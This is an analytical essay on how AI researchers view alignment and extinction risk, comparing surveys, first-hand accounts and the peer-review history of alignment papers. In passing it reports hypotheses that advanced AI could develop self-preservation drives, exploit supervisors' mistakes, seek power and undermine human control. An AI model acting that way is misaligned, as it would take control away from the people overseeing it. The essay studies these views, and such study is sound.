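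The 10% is inconsistent with the first 5%. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. When this happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, because a different group of only about 150 people had answered each question. It also suggested the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more probable because it sounds typical. The 2023 survey produced the same medians from samples of 1,321 and 661, with means of 16.2% and 19.4%, so noise is now the less likely explanation, and mentioning loss of control apparently makes people think of a more convincing story.

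An effect of that size makes 5% unreliable as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the typical respondent thought the chance was zero. In every version, including those from 2022, at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question. However, a quarter of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

These numbers are a poor guide to attitudes to alignment research. A person might give 20% and believe that no research can help, or give 0% and want far more work on interpretability because current models are unreliable. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three rounds, and the mean was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. Yet support for prioritising safety research was about 20 points higher in 2023 than in 2016, so a general increase in fear of extinction doesn't explain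 the rise.

In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind, which is plausible, though the question didn't specify whose concerns. A researcher could think both that films have misled the public about AI and that the real risk is 5%. An alignment researcher who met someone with both views at a conference might well remember only the first.

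### The dispute over method

Critics have objected that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, that people worried about AI were more likely to respond, that AI Impacts and its funders have an interest in existential risk, and that the questions lead respondents towards concern. Grace answered most of these objections in the FAQ.

She largely concedes the first, writing that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable and that one should treat them as rough estimates. The surveys' own results are the best evidence of this. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but those asked instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply gave a 50% chance only by 2116. HLMI's "every task" presumably includes the tasks of all occupations, so the second date should not be later. Asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given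 probability, doubled the expected wait for HLMI from 17 years to 34.

Estimates of the probability of extinction may be even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and co-workers in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Grace replies that someone whose true estimate was 0.0001% would have rounded it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject do not give lower numbers. This is a fair answer to the idea that people misreport a fixed belief, but a weaker one to the possibility that many had no fixed belief.

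The respondents' unreliable forecasts are not a reason to dismiss their answers about safety research, which are the more useful part of the survey. Researchers don't need to be good at prediction to say whether they think a problem is important or whether society should do more about it.

Participation bias could affect every question, and Grace's team reports several checks for it in the 2023 survey. Respondents answered on average 96% of the questions they saw, and 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the subject. About 15% of those who opened the survey answered nothing, but they could have seen at most three pages before leaving, and only the third mentioned extinction. The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. The share of people from industry among respondents was 61% of their share among non-respondents,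 and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Neither group's median answer on extinction differed much from everyone else's.

A response rate of 15% isn't unusual for a survey of this size, and Grace points out that a 2025 survey of AI researchers by University College London had a rate of 4%. But the results could still be biased, and public records don't show what non-respondents think of safety research. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Only 12 gave a reason, and two of them gave reasons connected to their views, such as disliking the attention paid to long-term risks.

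Grace's best argument is that the results hold without the people most likely to have a motive. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is convincing for the median, but it's less clear how the rest of the distribution changes with thought, because two tables in the journal article can't both be right if they describe the same people. In one, 71% of people who had thought a lot put more than a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes. In the other, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, which would mean that at least half gave 5% or less.

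AI Impacts has not published the same check for the safety questions, but the largest possible effect is easy to calculate. If all of the 10.3% wanted more safety research and gave Russell's problem one of the top two ratings, removing them would lower support for prioritising safety research from 70% to 67%, and the share choosing the top two ratings from 54% to 49%. Over-representation of the safety community therefore can't have produced either result.

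A subtler bias, in which mildly sympathetic people were more willing to spend 15 minutes on the future of AI, is harder to rule out. Support for more safety research among the 85% who did not respond would have to be below about 46%, or 24 points lower than among respondents, for supporters to be a minority of everyone contacted. That would be a large gap for a paid survey whose invitation did not mention safety, but it is possible.

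The objection about AI Impacts' interests has a basis in fact, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of the main funders of alignment research, paid for the work. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to introduce it. She is probably right that nobody adjusted the numbers, since the team registered its analysis plan for the 2023 survey in advance and published the anonymised answers.

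An organisation's interests can also influence which questions it asks and how it describes the answers, and AI Impacts is more open to criticism here. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace reported "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". In that survey, 70% considered Russell's problem at least moderately important, but 63% considered it less valuable to work on than other problems. One of the conclusions is surely that the problem deserves more work, so the support was for the premises.

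The objection about leading questions is the most serious one for the answers on safety research. Before rating Russell's problem, respondents read his argument but no reply to it. Three of the five answers began with "Yes", including the middle one, so someone with no strong opinion who chose the middle answer was counted as thinking the problem moderately important. Grace answers complaints about framing by pointing out that her team tests several wordings, but most of those tests concern forecasts. The questions about Russell's problem had only one version, and the question about priorities varied only in whether it included the extra example on bias.

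Leading wording probably raised the importance ratings in every round, but it can't easily explain why they rose after 2016, because the passage and the answer options stayed the same. The objection also applies less to the question about the value of working on the problem today, which has two favourable answers, two unfavourable ones and a neutral one, and makes respondents compare the problem with the rest of their field. Opinion on that question was evenly divided in 2023.

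## Surveys on worries and familiarity, and why survey results differ

AI Impacts gave respondents Russell's argument to read before they rated it. A team at University College London (UCL) avoided this kind of leading by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3% of the replies named existential risk and 4% alignment and control. Differences between the questions account for most of the gap between this 3% and the 70% who told AI Impacts that society should prioritise safety research more.

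### What researchers named first

The UCL team collected the names of 165,226 authors from four AI sections of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. In June and July 2024, it emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them and offered no payment. This group is wider than the machine learning community, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

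The paper's response rate of 7.6% is the share of people who started the survey (7,595 of 99,516). 5.3% finished it (5,318 people). The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, because it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Both the paper's 7.6% and the 4% that Grace quotes for this survey are therefore correct. AI Impacts counted everyone who answered at least one question, so its 15% should be compared with a figure between 5.3% and 7.6%.

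The open question drew 3,718 replies. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) ranked above alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%).

Because O'Donovan and colleagues split the replies into 51 categories, each percentage is small and the ranking depends on their choice of categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment were all separate. Together they cover at most 12% of replies, which would rank them above malicious use. Even that figure probably overstates how many people worried about misaligned AI, since the sample reply under "advanced AI" merely calls AGI "the most interesting one". O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about how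 people use AI, and found that nearly 25% of replies mentioned at least one of them. So when related categories are combined, harmful or careless use comes up roughly twice as often as dangerous AI systems, or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% figure a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that most researchers don't think of extinction first. But their abstract makes the stronger claim that only 3% "prioritise" existential risks, and because the question asked about one chief worry, it didn't measure how many people would have put extinction second.

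Respondents' main worries varied somewhat with their belief in AGI. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who agreed.

### High benefits and high risks together

In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 government survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% combines people who think the benefits are greater with people who think the two are balanced, and someone in the second group who expects enormous benefits may be very worried about the risks.

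An earlier survey suggests that such people are common. In March and April 2022, at about the time of Gates's interviews, Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 29,655 people in the US who had written AI-related papers. Most of the questionnaire was completed by 2,352 (8%), just under half of whom worked in computer and information science. They rated how likely AI was to bring each of five benefits, such as better health, and five risks, such as worse inequality. Bao used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41%, thought both the benefits and the risks likely. Another 23% expected mainly benefits and 21% mainly risks.

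The sizes of the smaller groups depend on the statistical model. Bao and two co-authors published a journal version in 2025, and according to O'Donovan and colleagues it classes 9.5% as sceptical, less than half the share in the dissertation. The group expecting both high risks and high benefits remains at 41%, so its size is the more dependable result.

Bao's survey covered five risks, but not extinction or loss of control, so it can't measure opinion on alignment. It also asked whether advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, the average answer was 2.3, and even the group most positive about AI averaged 2.7, below the midpoint. The attractive phrase "protecting society" may have lowered the scores. Still, even before ChatGPT, AI scientists evidently weren't eager to put speed first.

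A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) found the same combination of caution and enthusiasm. The survey, conducted for a report on the future of AI research, had 475 respondents, two thirds of them in universities. According to The Decoder, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, but 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. Opposition to a pause therefore does not reliably indicate indifference to safety. In the AI Impacts results, too, far more respondents wanted additional safety research than wanted slower progress.

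Among respondents who answered its questions on ethics and safety, AAAI also found that 67.5% considered AI ethics, safety and value alignment relevant to their own research, and that 72% favoured technical research as a way to make AI safer. Their most common ethical concern was misinformation, at 75%. These figures are weaker evidence of general opinion because respondents could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Only 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies), for example. The ethics and safety chapter does not give the number of people who answered, but its percentages fit a total of about 160, which would be about a third of all respondents. For instance, 79 of 160 is 49.38%, the reported share concerned about responsibility, and 115 of 160 is 71.88%, the exact share favouring technical research.

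### Familiarity with safety concepts

None of these surveys tested whether researchers knew what alignment researchers argue. Field (2025) asked about this directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

People with an interest in safety had more reason to take part than in the other surveys, because the consent form mentioned that participants would answer questions about AI safety concepts and read about a possible threat from AI or related material. Field also recruited a few safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the project. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which implies seven people, and the averages for industry participants imply only 14. Comparisons between those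 groups are therefore nearly worthless, and the useful results are those for academics and the whole sample.

In that sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can consistently think these risks are exaggerated and still want researchers to be concerned about them. "Catastrophic risks" also covers more than misaligned AI. One respondent wrote that the main misconception was attributing such risks to rogue AI instead of slow damage to society, such as growing inequality.

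Field then asked how well people knew four terms from the safety literature. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The table's middle column is the remainder after subtracting the two figures the paper gives.

| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Know a little | Have only heard of it, or never have |
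|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

The abstract wrongly states that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is higher, because the remaining 63% includes an unknown number who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

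About two thirds of the respondents to Field's survey knew at least a little about the alignment problem. In Gates's interviews in early 2022, only 41% of participants had heard of AI alignment. The samples are too different, and Field's is too self-selected, to measure the change, but the term has probably spread.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This matches Gates's finding that many researchers accepted an argument for alignment without having heard the word. The pattern is clearer in the machine learning half of the test, where some 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. A large share of people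 in machine learning do this or something close to it for a living, presumably without needing the name.

### Tools and agents

Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation, and they believe researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

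The evidence for this is that when Field linked every pair of statements with a correlation of at least 0.25, the links formed these two clusters. This shows that some beliefs tend to go together, but not that there are two kinds of researcher. Height and shoe size, for example, are strongly correlated, but most people are somewhere between tall with big feet and short with small ones. At least a fifth of respondents apparently agreed with both "catastrophic risks are overstated", which is in the tool cluster, and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", which is in the agent cluster.

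The UCL results don't fit two camps very well either. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Different people within that half of the sample may have held these two views. Even so, believing that AGI is coming evidently doesn't determine whether a researcher fears AI or wants it developed quickly.

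The clusters are more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. A researcher who expects AI to remain a tool without goals has no reason to accept the argument about shutdown, and explaining it again won't help unless the explanation addresses that assumption.

### Whether learning the arguments changes minds

Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching researchers the arguments would be a good way to persuade them.

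The evidence for this is weak. About 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% who agreed were about four people. None of the seven safety researchers could have agreed with the statement, because their average score was 1.29 out of 5. If all seven were among the 25, about 22% of the other 18 agreed, and part of the gap comes from including people who work on safety. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

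Familiarity with alignment and concern about it could be strongly correlated even if no argument had changed anyone's mind. One researcher might be alarmed by a new language model and learn the terms by reading about alignment because she is worried. Another might hear a talk on instrumental convergence, reject the argument and forget the details. If he later reports that he has only heard of the idea, the survey would count him as an unfamiliar sceptic. A third might join a laboratory where everyone discusses alignment, and pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues. All three cases would contribute to the correlation, but a lecture on alignment for every machine learning researcher might still persuade nobody.

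A randomised experiment can separate these explanations, and Field included one. Respondents rated nine statements, read a short text and rated the statements again. Software assigned each person one of four texts:

- the passage from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents a vivid scenario of the near future
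- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change could be due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Field interprets the small changes as a sign that people have robust world views, which they may defend against new arguments.

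The experiment can't support that either. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and few people revise their view of a technology in that time. Gates's interviews were much longer but had no comparison group. It is still unclear whether learning the arguments makes researchers more concerned.

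### How 70% and 3% can both be right

AI Impacts asked people to rate one thing, and they could support any number of others as well. The UCL team made them choose a single worry. This difference also affected answers on misinformation, a subject unrelated to extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% called false information such as deepfakes a substantial or extreme concern, but only 8.8% of UCL replies named misinformation. Researchers surely did not stop caring about deepfakes in the eight months between the surveys, so one might expect a tenfold drop from changing the question in this way. The drop from 70% to 3% is about twentyfold.

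Results also depend on whether respondents are given a list of answers. The UCL team also asked respondents to tick harms on a list, and use of data without consent was among the three they ticked most. In the open replies, 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% training data. A list reminds people of things they care about but would not have thought of, while people answering an open question tend to mention whatever is in the news or in their own work. Open questions are better for finding out what is on researchers' minds, but a list or a rating is usually better for finding out what they would support.

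The definition of safety research probably explains much of the remaining difference between survey results. AI Impacts defined it so broadly that someone worried mainly about black-box models, criminals using AI, false answers or bias could easily want more of it.

The surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts paid authors from six leading venues to take part, while the UCL team wrote to a broader group and paid nobody. A broader sample may well give different answers, since Bao found that life scientists who published on AI expected both smaller risks and smaller benefits from it than computer scientists did. Results can vary widely with the people asked and the date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls, neither of machine learning researchers, that asked in identical words whether mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should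 be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, but in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

Some people decline to answer a survey because of its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts questionnaire after reading it. He objected that many questions, "as in previous years", took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". A neutral invitation can't prevent such refusals among people who remember the earlier rounds. One refusal doesn't change a percentage. The UCL survey may have the opposite problem, because it dealt largely with responsibility and the social effects of AI, and researchers who care about those subjects had more reason to answer.

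The difference in survey dates is probably the least important reason the results differ. Support for more safety research was steady from 2022 to 2023, so it is unlikely to have fallen sharply by June 2024. Both results are now more than two years old.

The table shows how the answers can fit together, using 100 hypothetical researchers who answer both questions. The middle column roughly follows the UCL categories, merged so that each person has one main worry. The numbers on the right are made up, except for their total.

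| Chief worry | Researchers | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 3 | 3 |
| Alignment and control | 4 | 4 |
| Malicious use and misuse | 20 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Bias, errors and black-box models | 12 | 11 |
| Jobs, inequality and concentration of power | 15 | 9 |
| Hype and public misunderstanding | 10 | 3 |
| Everything else | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

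One of the 12 in the fifth row builds software that looks for tumours in scans, and she can't tell why it flags some scans. She wants more interpretability research but hasn't thought much about extinction. One of the 20 in the third row works on computer security. He thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and wants far more work on alignment, but he worries most about what criminals can do with the models they already have. Both are among the 70 who want more safety research, but not among the 3 who named extinction as their main worry. If the survey had asked for three worries instead of one, he would probably have listed extinction, and so might a dozen others.

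The same two totals are compatible with very different opinions of alignment. The number of the 100 who want more work on alignment in particular could be as low as 7, if the 63 supporters of safety research with other chief worries all resemble the tumour researcher, or as high as 70, if they all resemble the security researcher. Neither survey included a question that would distinguish these cases.

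The 3% is harder to reconcile with another AI Impacts result, the median 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Taken literally and weighed by the number of lives at stake, that chance would be a greater worry than hype, but people don't generally choose their worries this way. Someone may think nuclear war more likely than losing their job and still worry more about the job. Even so, if half of researchers firmly believed that the risk was 5% or more, more than 3 or 4 in 100 would probably name it unprompted. Many of them probably chose 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and didn't think about it much afterwards.

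## First-hand accounts and the experience of peer review

Anonymous surveys can show what researchers think of alignment, but not what they would say about it to a colleague, a supervisor or a reviewer. The best evidence of what they would say comes from people who raised the subject and remember the reaction. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has argued with other researchers about human extinction since he was a student. His serial memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, is the fullest account of how their response changed.

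### From silence to a research topic

Krueger started a master's degree at Montreal in 2013, in a leading group for deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). He already worried that AI might wipe people out. He supposed that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about the risk. A few did look forward to being replaced, but most hadn't thought about the risk. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

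The silence ended in 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea into the newspapers. Krueger thinks other researchers engaged with it only because they felt they had to defend their field in public. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, blamed the concern on people reading too much science fiction. He played down the concern on Canadian radio and posted the broadcast to the group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and 66 replies followed, 21 of them his own and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Bengio has since become a leading advocate of action on the risk.

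Krueger reprints the email in which he objected, which is better evidence than a later memory. In it, he told the group that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". In the memoir, he writes that virtually everyone he talked to during the same period mocked him or called him crazy. These accounts could both be true, since the field could have been gaining respect in some places while people laughed at it in others, but the email alone gives a milder impression.

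Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that most of the mockery had given way to politeness by 2016. Bengio now thought it good for a few people to study the problem, though he considered other problems more pressing. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and explain that they worked on computer vision. He felt that they were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs.

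Machine learning researchers took up alignment after large language models arrived. Krueger had expected curiosity to draw them in, since alignment raises the kind of foundational problem that scientists usually love, and he is still surprised that it didn't. He thinks they came because alignment methods were useful. GPT-3, released in 2020, could do a great deal, but only skilled users could get it to do so. Within a few years nearly everyone accepted alignment as a core technical problem, but the default attitude was that it posed no existential risk.

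In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, writing for readers who wanted to reduce existential risk, argued that the machine learning community makes progress on a problem once somebody has defined a measure of success. This may explain why usefulness mattered so much. Preference training has such a measure, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model's answer to the old one's. A student who raises that share from 50% to 60% has a result to publish. No comparable number exists for preventing extinction, and some of the researchers Gates interviewed that year complained that alignment had no well-defined questions.

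Krueger could see what people worked on more easily than why, and one of his recollections complicates the explanation. During the transition, he says, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. He recalls having this conversation about half a dozen times at every conference. If the professors didn't yet think alignment was useful, their students may have had another motive, perhaps curiosity or fear.

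### Who came to talk about extinction

Krueger remembers a second change, from 2021 and especially in 2022. Professors who had been in the field as long as he had were telling him that they were seriously worried about extinction and asking him what to do. He felt that the sceptics had become discouraged.

The AI Impacts surveys partly support this. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. If one researcher in ten had moved from 1% to 51%, the mean would have risen by five points and the median would hardly have changed. So a shift among a minority, including some professors, would fit both the surveys and the memoir. However, the mean was back at 9% in 2023, which doesn't fit steadily growing concern.

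Krueger's conversations can't show how large the minority was, because worried people had more reason to approach him. Suppose 2,000 people attend a conference and 100 of them fear extinction. If half of the worried people and 1% of the others seek him out, he talks to 50 worried people and 19 others. Nearly three quarters of the people he talks to are worried, compared with 5% of all attendees. He had also recently become a professor, so more people may have sought him out even if nobody's opinion had changed.

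Krueger's writing from the time has a different emphasis from the memoir. In *Facing AI Extinction*, an April 2023 comment article for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) asked why many of today's AI researchers dismissed the risk and why more experts weren't speaking up. This doesn't contradict the memoir, which doesn't claim that everyone took the risk seriously by then. But the article was meant to warn the public, so it emphasized that researchers were still dismissing the risk, while the memoir is a story of slow vindication.

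### What researchers could say aloud

Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He said this delayed the public debate by years. He was asking the committee to support an international slowdown or pause in AI development, so he had a reason to present the delay as serious. He also misdated ChatGPT's release to 2023, a small error that matters because he places the spread of concern among researchers before that release.

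He gave the committee no example of anyone whose career had suffered, but the fear could still have been reasonable. Hendrycks and Woodside estimated that doctoral students at the best American universities publish a median of two papers as lead author at top conferences over five or six years. A student who loses one of those because reviewers dislike its subject has lost half the usual total, even if nobody meant to punish them. Krueger remembers that, even in the 2020s, researchers who worried about extinction might drop hints about it to see how others reacted.

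Hendrycks and Woodside described much the same norm. They wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words in 2022, although "safety" was becoming more respectable through its association with robustness and reliability. People often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They traced part of this to the "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. They said talk of human-level AI had come to sound like talk of nuclear fusion, though it was somewhat more acceptable in companies than in universities. They also blamed safety researchers, who they thought had complained a lot and produced little good work. This criticism is more credible because both belonged to the safety community themselves.

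Hendrycks had already acted on this view of his audience. He has acknowledged that he and his co-authors left a full discussion of existential risk out of their 2021 paper for academics. This is stronger evidence of a norm than a recollection, because it shows a researcher changing what he published, but it doesn't show that the audience would have objected.

These accounts all come from people who were already worried. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, gave the academic side, telling Transformer that academics had regarded alignment researchers with the suspicion they would feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger similarly felt that people treated him like a cult member, and the agreement makes both accounts more believable. Listeners who politely changed the subject were probably often trying to get away from someone they saw as a recruiter,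 whatever they thought of the argument.

Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. In a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave some mundane reasons for its popularity, none of which requires anyone to change their mind about extinction: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza.

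As mechanistic interpretability became popular, it drew a different complaint. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing objected that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored the mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. People who make this complaint may be annoyed because they think the subject is well worth studying.

### Experience against surveys

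A reader of Hendrycks and Woodside's description asked how "toxic" could be right when most respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey had called Russell's problem at least moderately important. The reader asked whether a new survey would give a different result, or whether people's answers hadn't reflected what they felt.

Woodside replied that the sentence rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience, which was more recent than the survey. He added that surveys don't always convey how people feel about a research area or the people in it. Agreeing that an argument points at an important problem is also different from agreeing that people should work on it now, and over 60% of the same respondents considered the problem less valuable to work on than other problems.

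When AI Impacts repeated the survey that summer, that share had fallen to 40%, and 69% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. "Toxic" poorly describes what most respondents thought of safety research in 2022, though Woodside was right that the questions differ.

It may still have been a good description of how they behaved. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they think everyone else accepts it. A researcher might want more safety research but keep quiet, assuming that colleagues find the subject embarrassing. The colleagues notice the silence and draw the same conclusion. The worried researchers in Krueger's memoir gave careful hints, as this explanation predicts. But neither the surveys nor the memoir can confirm it, because nobody asked researchers what they thought their colleagues believed.

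A minority of sceptics can also have a large effect in peer review. In 2016, 30% of AI Impacts' respondents called Russell's problem unreal or unimportant. If every alignment paper had been assigned three reviewers at random from all the respondents, the chance of at least one dismissive reviewer would have been 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The dismissive share was 18% in 2022, which gives a chance of 45% even though more than four in five respondents took the problem seriously. In 2023 the share was 14%, which gives 36%. Conferences try to match papers to reviewers with relevant expertise, so the true figures were probably lower, and a dismissive reviewer may still give a fair score.

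### One paper's route to a conference

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which makes a case for existential risk from AI, changed before it was published at the main ICLR conference in 2024. Ngo and colleagues first posted it on a forum in August 2022 as an introduction for people familiar with machine learning. In that version, they wrote that without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable from a human perspective.

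The paper's claims became more cautious before it reached the conference. In a revision made after GPT-4's release, Ngo and colleagues wrote that AGIs "could" learn goals that conflict with human interests. The abstract still warned that misaligned AGIs might irreversibly undermine human control over the world, and the main text ended with a section on research directions.

In their ICLR abstract, Ngo and colleagues introduce a position paper on "the technical difficulty of fine-tuning hypothetical AGI systems" and include no sentence about losing control of the world. For the conference version, they also moved the research directions to an appendix and changed the definition of the problem from making AI pursue goals that match human values or interests to giving it any informally specified set of goals. After some examples of models reasoning about themselves, they added that some of the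 prompts had encouraged this.

The conference version still makes the central argument that preference training will encourage systems to exploit their supervisors' mistakes, develop misaligned goals and seek power. Its introduction still mentions earlier claims that such systems could threaten human civilisation, so anyone who read past the abstract would have seen the danger described.

Ngo and colleagues included a sentence that seems to address an objection. "As a note for this reviewed manuscript", they wrote, the paper mainly offers conceptual analysis of existing findings rather than new experiments or theory, and they called this typical of ICLR position papers. They may have been responding to a reviewer who asked what was new, or they may have expected the question. The paper did contain some small experiments. In one, GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about what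 it is and how its developers trained it.

Ngo and colleagues posted a version of the paper themselves on 19 March 2024, and its abstract kept the argument that, "without substantial effort to prevent it", AGIs could learn goals in conflict with human interests. This suggests that they made the abstract milder for the conference, not because they had changed their minds. The versions don't show whether reviewers demanded the change or the authors chose it before submission.

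The case shows that one of the main conferences would publish a largely conceptual paper about power-seeking AGI, with no benchmark to beat. It is weak evidence of how the average alignment paper fares, because the authors worked at OpenAI, Berkeley and Oxford, knew the deep learning literature well, and had written for this audience from the start. Someone making the same argument without those advantages might have fared worse.

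### A journal for alignment

Some alignment researchers find conferences too slow and avoid them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Others think that conferences reward the wrong work. In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay began setting up a journal to address both problems. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) announces its editors and scope, and reports that the staff are inviting selected authors to submit and plan to accept submissions from everyone in October.

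The founders argue that alignment research has no good place to be published. In their view, traditional journals are slow and lack people who know the literature, while machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capabilities and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. Workshops filter papers badly, and workshop papers don't count as formal publications. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get deep expert criticism.

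Their main remedy is to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. One tentative formula starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The editors would hide reviewers' names from authors during review, but would normally publish the names if the paper was accepted. One reviewer would also write a public abstract explaining the paper's strengths, weaknesses and who should read it, for another $300. Researchers could nominate themselves to review papers that interest them.

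This would probably make reviews more careful, since reviewers are usually unpaid. It could also help with the problem Cortes and Lawrence measured at NeurIPS, where a paper's fate depended heavily on which reviewers it got. Reviewers who choose a paper are more likely to think its question is worth asking. But they are also more likely to share the author's assumptions, and sceptics who think the whole subject is misguided have little reason to volunteer. The founders hope to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, which would reduce this risk.

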